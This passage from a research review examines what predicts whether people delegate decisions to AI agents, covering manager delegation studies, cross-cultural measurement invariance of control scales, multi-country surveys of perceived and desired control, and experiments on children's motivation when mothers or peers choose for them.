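*Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of whether managers would let an AI assistant talk to their employees. The researchers preregistered the studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The studies tested whether concern about losing control in a particular situation made people reluctant to delegate. None of them measured desire for control as a personality trait.

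In the first study, 206 American managers said they would use an assistant to collect feedback from their staff 44 percent of the time, on average. Raveendhran and colleagues interpret that figure as reluctance because it is below 50 percent, though there is no obvious reason why a manager with no preference would split the work equally. When managers explained when and why they wouldn't use the assistant, 28 percent mentioned keeping control and 53 percent mentioned showing that they cared.

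The second study varied control directly by having 1,199 adults imagine managing a team of 20. Half read that managers could fully customize the AI, and half read that it followed preset rules that managers couldn't fully change. Those with the customizable AI said they would use it 29 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others. This difference accounted for 0.7 percent of the variance, so control had only a small effect. Making the AI's sample message warmer had about twice the effect on willingness to use it (32 versus 22 percent).

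When another 302 managers considered either an AI assistant or a human one, they preferred the human, but control didn't explain why. They expected about as much control with the AI (3.98 on a seven-point scale) as with the human (4.15). They may have cared a lot about control but expected to lose a similar amount either way. This suggests that a person with a high desire for control might avoid delegating to anyone, and so be no more resistant to AI than to a human assistant.

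The final study came closest to observing real delegation. The researchers told 599 managers that they were leading an online team, and revealed only afterwards that it didn't exist. The managers had to choose how to get feedback on six topics. They chose the AI for 71 percent of operational topics, such as deadlines, and for 31 percent of sensitive ones, such as bullying. By a rough calculation, the type of topic accounted for 19 percent of the variance. A separate group of managers had said they would want somewhat more control over feedback on sensitive topics than on operational ones (4.98 against 4.56 out of 7), but the gap was much larger for wanting to show care (5.86 against 4.53). Control may therefore have been a minor reason why managers chose the AI less often for sensitive topics.

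### Whether using AI changes locus of control

A correlation between locus of control and AI use could also arise because using AI changes what people believe about their own influence. Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, tested this with 462 American adults, who each wrote a LinkedIn profile summary. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with a standard AI assistant, with an assistant that suggested personal, active wording, or with one that suggested formal, passive wording. Before and after writing, participants rated the same four kinds of statement that Liebherr and colleagues used.

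Locus of control shifted by an average of only 0.027 points towards internal on a five-point scale, and Fu and colleagues found no significant differences between writing alone and writing with any of the assistants. They emphasize instead that employed participants shifted slightly towards internal (0.048) while the others shifted slightly towards external (−0.03). But these averages include people who wrote without AI, and writing about one's career may be more encouraging for someone who has a job. The researchers also didn't assign employment at random, so the difference is weak evidence of an effect of AI.

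The participants wrote for about five minutes on average, which is very little time to change a general belief about life. Someone who lets an agent handle her money for three years may still come to feel less able to manage it, as Bandura warned about people who rely on proxies. Testing this would require following people for much longer and comparing them with similar people who kept making their own decisions.

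Fu and colleagues' experiment could also have tested the original prediction. They measured locus of control before the task and then recorded how much of each text the AI wrote, which averaged 55 percent among employed participants and 47 percent among the others. But they don't report whether the locus of control scores predicted this share. Even that result would only show how much writing people handed over, since a participant who accepted every suggestion could still decide what to publish.

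### How much the scales explain, and why it is so little

No published study seems to have given people Burger and Cooper's desire for control scale and then observed what they delegated to an AI system, so the share of variance in delegation that it explains is unknown. For locus of control, the best available figures, 1 and 6 percent, are for reported well-being rather than delegation. In the more relevant experiment by Freundt and colleagues, locus of control was unrelated to how much people would pay to choose. So far there is little reason to configure anyone's agent based on either score.

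More specific beliefs predict delegation better than desire for control or locus of control. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand grammar, travel and image questions to an AI when they believed it would be correct. General trust in automation also predicted more delegation, but need for cognition and knowledge of AI showed no reliable effect. Wheeler and colleagues likewise found that people preferred more automation when they trusted the AI, had already used it for the task or expected to save money, and less when they worried about losing personal fulfilment. These factors can easily outweigh a general liking for control. For example, a woman who hates being told what to do may let an agent file her expenses because she has seen it do so correctly fifty times.

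There is also a statistical reason to expect weak results. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that personality scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation, which is 9 percent of the variance. Part of the reason is that one decision is a poor sample of someone's usual behaviour. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour measure).

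Suppose the true correlation between desire for control and a person's general tendency to keep decisions is 0.5, and the reliability of a single decision as a measure of that tendency is 0.2. Both figures are invented. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.78, as in McCutcheon's first group, the observed correlation would be about 0.20, and the score would explain 4 percent of the variance in that decision. Averaging 20 comparable decisions by each person would raise the reliability of the behaviour measure to 0.83, and the score would then explain about 16 percent of the variance in the average.

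Most of the AI studies have measured attitudes or a few choices, so they may have missed a real tendency that would show up over months of use. A questionnaire might eventually help predict how many approvals a user will want over a year, but it would still be a poor guide to whether she wants to approve the next payment.

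## Whether a questionnaire score means the same thing in different countries

Suppose researchers give the Desirability of Control Scale to adults in Canada and Japan, and the Canadians average 104 while the Japanese average 96. The two populations could still want the same amount of control. A translator has reworded the statements, people in the two countries may use the rating scale differently, and the samples may contain different kinds of people. Any of these could produce an eight-point gap or hide a real difference.

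### Trait, loading and intercept

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the usual model of how a person responds to one statement in a questionnaire:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The trait is what researchers want to measure, such as desire for control. The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept is the part of the score that doesn't depend on the trait, so it is higher for a statement that almost everyone finds easy to agree with. The error covers everything else, such as a bad mood or a misreading, and averages about zero in a large group.

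Suppose two countries both have an average trait of 5 and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 0.5 in the first country and 1.2 in the second, perhaps because the translator chose a milder word. The average score is 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5 in the first country and 1.2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 in the second, a gap of 0.7 even though the trait is the same. Different intercepts can also hide a real difference in the trait. If the first country's average trait were 5.875, both countries would score 5.2.

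If one country scores 4.5 on a statement and another scores 5.2, researchers can't tell from that statement alone whether the difference comes from the trait or from the statement. They have a better chance with several statements about the same trait. If the second country scores 0.7 higher on one statement and the same on the others, the difference probably comes from that statement, since a real difference in the trait should affect them all.

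### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Measurement invariance doesn't require countries to have equal scores, only comparable ones. Researchers usually test it in three steps, each stricter than the last.

Configural invariance means that the same statements measure the same trait in every country. To test it, researchers check that the model describes the responses well in each country and that every statement has a reasonably large loading. A scale could fail if people in one country agreed that others know what is best for them because they wanted less control, while people in another agreed out of politeness. Passing this test alone does not justify comparing any numbers between countries.

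Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers test this by forcing them to be equal and checking how much worse the model fits, often using the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a common rule, the scale fails if the CFI falls by more than about 0.01. If it passes, researchers can compare between countries how the trait relates to other things, such as age. Unequal loadings can make that comparison misleading. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, and desire for control falls equally with age in both, the scores will fall only half as fast in the second.

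Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well, and researchers test it in the same way. They can compare country averages with confidence only if it holds. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review which found that very few comparative studies in the social sciences test for invariance before making comparisons.

Even a scale that passes all three steps can mislead, because the tests compare statements with one another. If every intercept in the second country were 0.7 higher, every average would be 0.7 higher. The model would fit just as well, and researchers would infer a difference of 0.875 in the trait when there was none.

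### Agreeing with everything and avoiding extremes

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they are about. If this is more common in one country, it can raise that country's average score. For example, suppose a scale has 15 statements expressing a wish for control and 5 expressing a wish for less, which are scored in reverse. If people in one country agree half a point more with every statement, they gain 7.5 points on the 15 and lose 2.5 on the 5, so their total is 5 points too high. With ten statements of each kind, the effect would cancel out. Rotter's locus of control scale avoids the problem by making people choose between two statements.

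People in some cultures also prefer the middle of a rating scale to its ends. Balancing the statements doesn't help, because this preference pulls every rating towards the midpoint. If people in another country wanted as much control as Burger and Cooper's students, who averaged about 100 on the Desirability of Control Scale, but moved every rating halfway to the midpoint, they would average only about 90. They would seem to want less control only because they gave more moderate ratings.

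### Comparing oneself with compatriots

People judge themselves against those around them, so self-ratings can conceal a real difference between countries, and they can conceal more when that difference is larger. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) named this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* For example, a woman of thirty who asks her parents about every large purchase might call herself independent if her friends also ask theirs about small ones, but dependent in a country where her friends ask about nothing.

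Many psychologists believed that East Asians were more collectivist and less individualist than North Americans. Heine and colleagues found 76 published comparisons, of which 42 supported this belief and 34 pointed the opposite way, a split that could easily be chance. Yet when they asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan about 23 statements from a standard questionnaire, the academics' answers on balance supported the expected difference on every statement.

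They then asked 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada to rate themselves on the questionnaire three times. When it named no comparison group, the Canadians scored higher on independence but no lower on interdependence. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians scored clearly higher on independence and clearly lower on interdependence, as expected. When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the difference in independence disappeared, and the Canadians rated themselves as more interdependent than the Japanese did.

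Participants in that study may have been comparing themselves with a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore also compared groups within each country, without mentioning any comparison group. Canadian students of European descent scored as more independent and less interdependent than those of Asian descent, and Japanese students who had spent time in the West differed in the same way from those who had not. But the Canadians as a whole scored higher than the Japanese on both independence and interdependence.

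This fits the reference-group effect, but a stronger tendency among Canadians to agree with statements would also explain it. The Japanese students who went abroad may also have been more independent before they left. The differences within countries were small, at 1 to 4 percent of the variance. The earlier study is better evidence because the same people changed their ratings when the comparison changed.

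Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, looked for the effect in large international surveys that ask people to rate their social and economic status. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth, but people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher. This is good evidence against a strong version of the effect. But Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison, and a weaker effect could shrink a gap between countries without removing it. People also probably know more about how rich their country is than about how often foreigners let their parents decide things.

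### How control scales have done

*The Rotter Locus of Control Scale in 43 Countries* (Smith, Trompenaars and Dugan, 1995) is the largest comparison of Rotter's scale. It used multidimensional scaling, which places similar responses close together on a map, to analyse responses from 9,140 business employees. The analysis identified three dimensions. One ran from mastery over the environment to harmony with it, another separated individualist countries from collectivist ones, and the third was mainly about luck.

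Two countries could therefore have the same average on Rotter's single score for different reasons, one because people there believe in luck and the other because they value harmony with their surroundings. The analysis helps show what the scale measures, but it doesn't test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across countries, so there is some doubt about older comparisons of average scores, including those in which Japanese participants seemed more external than Americans.

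Nießen, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *The Internal–External Locus of Control Short Scale–4 (IE-4)*, did run such a test, on 468 adults in the UK and 474 in Germany. Their scale has two internal statements and two external ones. Their first model assumed equal loadings in the two countries and fitted well, with a CFI of 0.986. When they also forced the intercepts to be equal, the CFI fell to 0.793, a drop about nineteen times as large as is usually allowed. Researchers can therefore use the scale to compare how locus of control relates to other things in the two countries, but not to compare the countries' average scores.

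The ratings of the internal statements suggest what went wrong. Germans scored 0.94 points higher than the British on "I'm my own boss" (4.14 against 3.20 out of 5), but only 0.31 points higher on "If I work hard, I will succeed" (3.91 against 3.60). If the two groups differed only in internal locus of control, the gaps should be about the same. Perhaps some British employees took "I'm my own boss" literally and disagreed because they have a boss.

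Internal and external beliefs were also positively correlated in the UK (0.21) and negatively correlated in Germany (−0.46). People in the two countries may think about control differently, or the British sample may have contained more people who agree with everything. Such people score higher on both scales, because agreeing with any of the four statements raises one of the two scores.

The result matters for research on AI because Liebherr and colleagues used a scale with the same design. They found a stronger link between internal locus of control and reported well-being in their Arab sample than in their British one. Interpreting that gap as a cultural difference requires, at a minimum, equal loadings in both samples, and a test in Britain and Germany can't establish this for Arab respondents.

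The Desirability of Control Scale has similar alphas in English and Hebrew, which suggests that it is reliable in both languages but is little evidence that average scores are comparable. If everyone in Israel rated every statement half a point higher, the alpha would stay the same. Anyone comparing countries on this scale would need to test the intercepts in those countries.

Results for related scales vary. *Normal Personality, the Dark Triad, Proactive Attitude and Perceived Employability* found that in Belgium, Switzerland and Togo, a scale of proactive attitude failed scalar invariance, while a scale of perceived employability passed. *Adolescent well-being and learning in times of COVID-19* reports adequate scalar fit across eight countries, including India and the United States, for a model that included whether pupils' basic psychological needs were met. Comparing averages across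 countries may therefore sometimes be valid, but a scale that passes in one set of countries may fail in another.

### Who fills in the questionnaires

Even when a scale is perfectly invariant, country averages can differ because the samples contain different mixes of people. In *Locus of control and affectivity by gender and occupational status*, Smith, Dugan and Trompenaars studied 4,599 managers and employees in 14 countries and found that men and people in senior positions had a more internal locus of control. Suppose managers average 14 on an internality score and other staff average 12 in every country. A country whose sample is half managers will average 13, and one whose sample is a fifth managers will average 12.4.

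Many samples also come from a narrow range of countries. Psychologists had often drawn conclusions about people in general from participants in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that these participants are often unusual by world standards. A scale developed with them may leave out things that matter elsewhere. For example, a questionnaire about making one's own decisions and leading others could miss the control people get through a family or a go-between.

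Research on how people use computers has the same weakness. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that work presented at CHI, a leading conference in the field, relies mostly on WEIRD samples. It also reports that only 28 of 3,286 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in CHI's proceedings and four other prominent publications focused on culture. A later count, covering 2010 and 2016 to 2020, found that 58 CHI papers, or 1.6 percent, dealt explicitly with culture. This research offers little to designers who want to know how much users in Lagos or Jakarta would let an agent decide.

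### What to do when a scale fails

One remedy is partial invariance, which means letting the faulty statements differ between countries and comparing averages using the rest. *The development of a brief version of the Lexington Attachment to Pets*, about a scale of how attached people are to their pets, offers a simple example. The scale failed scalar invariance across countries, but its developers achieved partial invariance by letting 8 of its 21 thresholds differ. (Thresholds are the points at which people move from one response to the next, and do a similar job to intercepts.)

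This works less well for very short scales. Nießen and colleagues treated the statement about hard work as the faulty one and estimated that the British were almost a point less internal than the Germans. If they had treated "I'm my own boss" as faulty instead, the gap would have been about a third of that. With only two statements, it's impossible to tell from the data which is faulty.

Loadings and intercepts are also unlikely to be exactly equal across dozens of countries. The alignment method estimates each country's average by assuming that most loadings and intercepts are about the same everywhere and only a few differ. A related Bayesian method allows many differences as long as they are small. Neither can correct a bias that shifts a country's answers to every statement by the same amount.

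Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue in *The mismeasure of culture* that invariance tests are often inappropriate for comparing societies. They say psychologists developed the tests to select individual students and employees fairly, where cultural influences on a score are a nuisance, but those influences may be what researchers want to study when they compare societies. They would rather check whether country averages correlate with relevant outside measures. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, agrees that invariance shouldn't be a requirement for comparing countries but questions whether such correlations are enough.

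The doubt is reasonable because a biased scale would still correlate with national wealth if people in poorer countries tended to agree with every statement. A correlation across many countries is also much better evidence for their rough ranking than for the size of the gap between any two of them. A developer would need to know the size of that gap to set different defaults in Canada and Japan.

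A similar dispute began in 2021, when Welzel and colleagues claimed that failed invariance tests are inconclusive and have little consequence for research on values. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replied that several of their key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison between groups. Most of this dispute concerns comparisons between countries. Self-ratings are safer to compare within one country, where people mostly share a language and a reference group.

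### Using behaviour instead

Researchers can also observe what people do instead of using rating scales. Heine and colleagues cite work in which the predictions of experts on Chinese and American culture matched people's responses to concrete scenarios about values, but not their ratings of the same values. They also cite research in which people from the northern and southern United States differed only weakly in their attitudes to physical aggression, but more in their behaviour and physiological reactions.

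The equivalent for decision authority is to offer people a real choice between deciding and delegating, as Freundt and colleagues did when they measured what people would pay to choose for themselves. That price doesn't depend on what someone means by "strongly agree", but it does depend on how much the money is worth to them, so the same stakes could produce different prices in a rich country and a poor one. People in different countries may also expect different things of the stranger who would choose for them. Outside the laboratory, office workers in one country may approve more of an agent's actions than office workers in another simply because their employers require them to.

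## Multi-country surveys of how much control people have and want

Many psychologists assume that people in Western or individualist cultures want more control over their lives than people in Eastern or collectivist ones. In *Exploring Cultural Differences in the Extent to Which People Perceive and Desire Control* (2019), Hornsey, Greenaway and colleagues found that more than 100 of the roughly 400 papers citing Weisz and colleagues' 1984 article on Japan and America used it to support this broader claim. They tested the claim with two surveys, one of how much control people feel they have and one of how much they want.

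### What the two surveys asked

The first used answers from 48,951 people in 38 countries to the World Values Survey, which interviews nationally representative samples, mostly face to face. Between 2010 and 2014, respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they felt they had over how their lives turned out. These ratings correlated at 0.38 with life satisfaction. In an earlier round, they correlated at only 0.26 with how free people felt to make decisions at work. A country could therefore score high partly because its people are content.

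In the second survey, 4,726 adults in 27 nations, recruited from an online panel, rated six statements from Burger and Cooper's Desirability of Control Scale. Three are about running one's own life: making one's own decisions, avoiding being told what to do, and having a job with a lot of control. The other three are about power over other people: leading them, influencing what they do, and giving them orders. A shopkeeper who insists on making her own decisions but doesn't want to lead anyone would get a middling score, even though the first three statements are more relevant to whether she would let an AI agent decide for her.

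### How much of the variation lies between countries

Hornsey and colleagues began with a model that used only each person's country. Differences between countries accounted for 8.7 percent of the variance in perceived control and 10 percent in desire for control. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

Differences between nations account for 10 percent of the variance in desire for control. With that share, a random person from the nation ranked fifth of the 27 would score higher than a random person from the nation ranked fifth from the bottom only about two thirds of the time. Some of the variation within nations is measurement error, but judging by the reliability of the six statements, removing it would raise the share between nations only to about 13 percent.

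The next model added personal characteristics. In the first survey these were age, gender, political orientation, income, education, employment, marital status and number of children; the second survey included only the first five. They clearly improved the predictions, but only slightly. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that they explained about 4 percent of the variance in perceived control and 3 percent in desire for control. Someone who knew a user's country, age, gender, income and education would still have very little idea how much control that user wants.

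### Individualism, holistic cultures and Japan

Hornsey and colleagues then tested three explanations for the differences between countries. The first was individualism, which they measured using country scores from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They also used his scores for acceptance of unequal power, discomfort with uncertainty, and competitiveness. The second was whether a culture is "holistic", meaning that it has been influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions emphasize that everything is connected and always changing, which might make individual control seem less realistic or less important. The third was that Japan is simply different from everywhere else.

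The table gives standardized effects. Each is the number of standard deviations by which control changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large, in either direction, if the true effect were zero.

| Predictor | Perceived control, 38 countries | Desire for control, 27 nations |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | −0.11 (p = 0.087) | 0.04 (p = 0.690) |
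| Non-holistic rather than holistic culture | 0.11 (p = 0.042) | 0.14 (p = 0.012) |
| The same comparison without Japan | 0.07 (p = 0.210) | 0.10 (p = 0.055) |
| Japan rather than any other country | −0.10 (p = 0.027) | −0.13 (p = 0.026) |

None of Hofstede's four scores, including individualism, predicted either measure. The result for perceived control is strong evidence against the usual claim that people in individualist countries feel more in control. The 95 percent confidence interval for individualism runs from −0.22 to 0.02, so they are unlikely to feel noticeably more in control and may feel slightly less.

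The evidence on desire for control is weaker because the interval is much wider, from −0.17 to 0.26. An effect of 0.26 would explain only about 7 percent of the differences between individuals, but it would explain about two thirds of the variance between nations because national averages differ so little. With only 27 nations in the survey, we can't rule out that individualism is important in explaining why people in some nations want more control than people in others.

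People in holistic cultures scored lower on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant once Hornsey and colleagues removed Japan, so they concluded that Japan was largely responsible. That conclusion may be too strong for desire for control, because removing Japan only reduced the effect from 0.14 to 0.10, which narrowly missed significance. It also left five holistic samples (China, Hong Kong, India, Singapore and South Korea), too few to detect a modest difference easily.

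Japan had the lowest average on both measures. Its desire for control was significantly below that of every other nation, and its perceived control was significantly below that of every country except Russia. The standardized effect is equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, so a random person from elsewhere would score higher than a random Japanese person about 70 percent of the time. This effect looks small in standardized form because Japan is only one of the 27 nations.

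Hornsey and colleagues suggest that Japan may be so low because of Buddhism, which emphasizes accepting things as they are, perhaps together with an unusually strong concern for other people's feelings. Buddhism alone can't be the explanation, because most Thais are also Buddhist and Thailand scored significantly higher than Japan in the first survey. Any explanation for Japan's score is hard to test, because Japan is a single country that differs from the others in so many ways.

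Mexico, which researchers usually class as collectivist, had the highest average on both measures. Hornsey and colleagues hadn't expected this and knew of no theory that would explain it.

### Whether the averages are comparable

The six statements were reasonably reliable in every nation, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.83. Hornsey and colleagues also tested measurement invariance, or whether the statements worked the same way across nations. The CFI was an acceptable 0.91 when they held the loadings equal in every nation. When they held the intercepts equal as well, it fell below 0.82, a drop at least nine times as large as researchers usually allow.

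Hornsey and colleagues still concluded that the scale passed. They relied on another index, the RMSEA, which is lower when a model fits better and should be below 0.08. It was 0.028 with equal intercepts. They discounted the CFI because of a rule that it is uninformative when a baseline model, which assumes that the statements are unrelated, has an RMSEA below 0.158, and theirs had an RMSEA of 0.063.

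This baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the alphas. If the statements were related closely enough to produce alphas of 0.71 to 0.83, the baseline model should have fitted badly, with an RMSEA of roughly 0.23 to 0.35. Perhaps the software didn't adjust the RMSEA for analysing 27 nations at once. The usual adjustment multiplies it by the square root of the number of groups, here about 5.2. That would raise the baseline RMSEA to 0.33, so there would be no reason to discount the CFI. It would also raise the equal-intercept model's RMSEA to 0.15, which is a poor fit.

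The scale therefore probably doesn't support precise comparisons of national averages, so the result for individualism and the size of Japan's gap are less certain. This matters less for the conclusion that people within a nation differ widely.

People may also have compared themselves with their compatriots, which would shrink the gaps between nations. Hornsey and colleagues think this is less of a problem for control than for traits that others can see, because wanting control is private. That is plausible for enjoying making one's own decisions, but less so for preferring to lead, since others can see who leads. Hornsey and colleagues also point out that Japan stood out anyway, but such comparisons could still have hidden smaller differences.

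### Smaller comparisons

*To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master* (Eisen, Ishii and colleagues, 2016) gave the full 20-statement scale to 298 students and 343 other adults in Japan, Germany and the United States. Participants also imagined choosing between a job that suited their own ambitions and one their family preferred. Each person's choice and reasons together received a score from 1 to 9, with higher scores for putting one's own ambitions first.

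| Group | Desire for control (1–7) | Own ambitions over family's wishes (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 4.39 | 6.18 |
| German students | 4.97 | 7.02 |
| American students | 4.95 | 6.54 |
| Japanese adults | 4.16 | 5.04 |
| German adults | 4.96 | 6.14 |
| American adults | 4.95 | 5.88 |

Country accounted for 13 percent of the variance in desire for control among the students and 24 percent among the other adults, compared with 10 percent in the 27-nation survey. The larger shares are unsurprising because Japan was one of only three countries. Reading only comparisons of Japan with Western countries gives an exaggerated idea of how much cultures differ in general.

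Japanese adults averaged 0.16 points above the scale's midpoint, compared with 0.95 for Americans, and a tendency to choose middle ratings probably doesn't explain the difference. If the Japanese had wanted as much control but moved all their ratings towards the middle, their scores would have been much more tightly bunched than the Americans', but their standard deviation was only slightly smaller (0.58 against 0.74). Japanese participants may still have been more reluctant to describe themselves as leaders. The scale's expected structure also fitted the data poorly in all three countries, with comparative fit indices from 0.66 to 0.81, although Eisen and colleagues called the fit moderately good.

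In the job scores, non-student adults who wanted more control gave less weight to their family's wishes, which suggests how desire for control might affect a real decision. Among these adults, desire for control statistically explained about 40 percent of the gap between the Japanese and each of the other groups. But after accounting for country, it explained only about 4 to 7 percent of the differences between individuals. Even the Japanese students leaned towards their own ambitions on average, and the non-student Japanese adults were almost exactly midway between their own ambitions and their family's wishes.

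Other small comparisons don't show a general divide between individualist and collectivist cultures. *Relationship of perceived stress with depression* (2008) found that perceived control, stress, anxiety and depression were related in broadly similar ways among 191 Iranian and 197 American students. According to Hornsey and colleagues, the same study found no difference between the two groups in desire for control. They also cite research in which European Americans cared more about influencing others than Hong Kong Chinese did, but no more than Asian Americans did.

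In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people how much freedom they would choose if they could have any amount. In two studies with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, people in holistic cultures chose less than others did. They also chose less happiness, health and intelligence, so they may have preferred moderation in general. Their ideals for society were no more moderate than other people's, which makes it less likely that they were just avoiding the ends of the scale.

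### Larger surveys since 2019

*Age differences in free will and control perceptions across the lifespan* (Chopik, Confer and Motyl, 2023) analysed the same question about perceived control in two much larger datasets, from the European Values Survey (160,382 people in 48 countries) and the World Values Survey (320,941 people in 99 countries). Individualism had no clear effect in the European data. In the World Values Survey, people in more individualist countries felt slightly less in control. A different measure of individualism had no effect. The World Values Survey data are only partly an independent check, because Hornsey and colleagues used data from the same survey programme.

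Indulgence, Hofstede's term for how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves, was the only cultural score that predicted perceived control in both sets. People in more restrained countries felt less in control. Chopik and colleagues suggest that strict norms make people feel constrained. However, Hofstede's co-author Michael Minkov built the indulgence score partly from national answers to the same question about control, so the correlation is partly circular.

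Perceived control fell slightly with age, by about a quarter to half a point on the ten-point scale between 20 and 70. This may reflect when people were born rather than ageing. It also doesn't show that older people want less control.

Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies*, surveyed 12,779 people online to test whether people who are short of money feel less in control. On average they did, with a modest correlation of −0.18, but the correlation ranged from −0.51 to 0.31 across societies. It was weaker in poorer and more collectivist societies and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in those with less generous welfare.

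Hilbert and colleagues suggest that collectivist and traditional values may protect people's sense of control when money is short. Another possible explanation is that people in some societies agree more readily with any statement. Participants reported both financial scarcity and control by agreeing with statements, so this habit would raise the correlation between the two and might explain why it was positive in some places. If Hilbert and colleagues are right, two countries with the same average sense of control could still differ in who feels in control, because lacking money would matter much more in one than in the other.

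### What similar averages can hide

These surveys measure control in general, so countries could have the same average and still differ in which decisions people want to keep. Suppose people in two countries rate from 0 to 10 how much they want the final say over their career, their medical treatment and their savings. In the first country the average ratings are 9 for career, 3 for medical treatment and 6 for savings, and in the second they are 3, 9 and 6. Both countries average 6, but an agent that left career decisions to the user and made medical decisions itself would suit people in the first country and annoy people in the second.

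Countries could also differ in whom people allow to decide. The Desirability of Control Scale mentions being told what to do by "someone else", which could mean a parent, a manager or an official. Two young men might dislike taking orders equally, and so get the same score, even if the one in Seoul is happy for his mother to choose his flat and the one in Toronto would let only an estate agent narrow down the options. Low scores are also ambiguous, because some people who want little personal control may still want their group to have a lot, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' Japanese results suggest. Such people might be content to let their co-workers settle a question but object if the co-workers handed it to a machine.

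## Experiments on choices made by parents, peers and experts

General questions about control don't show whether people mind losing a decision to their mother as much as losing it to a stranger. In 1999, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published two experiments that compared these cases. Some American children made a choice themselves, while others had it made for them by someone they knew or by an outsider.

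Earlier experiments had mostly found that people are keener on a task when they have some choice about it, even a trivial one. A later meta-analysis of 41 studies (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) found the same on average, with a stronger effect for children than for adults. But such experiments often compare people who choose with people for whom an experimenter chooses. If the second group is less motivated, it may be because they dislike losing the choice or because they dislike having a stranger make it.

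### Mothers, classmates and strangers

The first experiment, which Iyengar describes in her talk *The art of choosing*, took place in Japantown, San Francisco, with Asian American and European American children aged seven to nine. A woman called Miss Smith let one group pick one of six piles of anagram puzzles and a marker to write with. She told a second group which puzzles and marker to use, and told a third group that their mothers had picked for them.

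The mothers hadn't actually chosen anything. According to a 2011 blog post also called *the art of choosing*, the second and third groups got the same puzzles and marker colours that the first group had chosen. Real mothers might have picked easier puzzles, or ones that suited their children better. With the same puzzles for everyone, any difference between the groups should come from who the children believed had chosen.

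Comparing the children who chose with those who followed Miss Smith shows the effect of losing a choice to a stranger. Neither Miss Smith's group nor the mothers' group had any choice, so comparing those two shows whether it matters who chooses.

The European American children solved about two and a half times as many puzzles when they chose for themselves as when someone else chose, whether that was Miss Smith or their mother. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mother had chosen, next best when they chose for themselves, and worst when Miss Smith chose. Without the group who thought their mother had chosen, Iyengar and Lepper would have seen both sets of children do worse when someone else chose, and might have concluded that the Asian American children simply cared less about choosing.

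The second experiment used classmates instead of mothers. *What Drives Whom?* (Hernandez and Iyengar, 2001) describes how Asian American and European American fifth graders played a computer maths game. Some made about six choices unrelated to the maths, such as which icon to use as their game piece. Others got the same icons but believed that their classmates or third graders at a rival school had picked them. Iyengar and Lepper then measured how hard the children wanted the problems to be, how engaged they were, how much they liked maths and how much they learned.

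The pattern was similar. European American children were more motivated and learned more when they chose for themselves than when classmates or third graders chose for them. Asian American children were most motivated and learned most when their classmates chose, followed by when they chose for themselves, and least when the third graders chose. The theory of independent and interdependent selves predicts these results. Still, it is surprising that who chose an icon could affect how much maths the children learned.

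But it's not clear why the Asian American children did better when their mothers or classmates chose for them. A mother knows her child's tastes, has authority over him, and may ask him later how the puzzles went. The third graders were younger than the children playing the game, and were also strangers and rivals. Any of these differences could explain why the Asian American children did worse with the third graders' choices. Iyengar and Lepper call the preferred choosers trusted, but the experiments varied the relationship rather than trust itself.

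The experiments also measured how children responded after someone had made a choice, but the children never had the chance to delegate it. A girl might work hardest on the puzzle her mother picked and still want to pick the next one herself. The results are therefore good evidence that some people lose little when the right person decides for them, but only indirect evidence that they would hand over the decision.

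Some research on adults suggests similar differences. In a 1993 study by Earley that Hernandez and Iyengar cite, American factory workers performed better when they were individually responsible for their work, and Chinese workers performed better when their group was responsible. In a 1999 study, Cialdini and colleagues asked American and Polish participants whether they would fill out a survey, after prompting them to consider how often they or their peers had agreed to such requests. The Polish participants gave more weight to what their peers had done than to what they had done themselves, while the Americans gave relatively more weight to their own past behaviour. People in both studies kept some control over what they did, so this is evidence about a group's influence, not about letting the group decide.

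### Closeness to the person who chooses

If Asian American children did well because they felt close to their mothers, the effect should be weaker for children who didn't feel close to theirs. Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this with children in Hong Kong, most of them ten or eleven years old.

The first study looked at real choices. Of 56 pupils attending optional after-school courses, 33 had chosen the course themselves and 23 were taking one their mothers had chosen. The pupils rated how willing they were to attend, how interesting the course was and how much they liked it, and answered questions about how warm or rejecting their mothers were. Pupils whose mothers had chosen were less motivated on average, but the difference appeared only among those who felt less close to their mothers.

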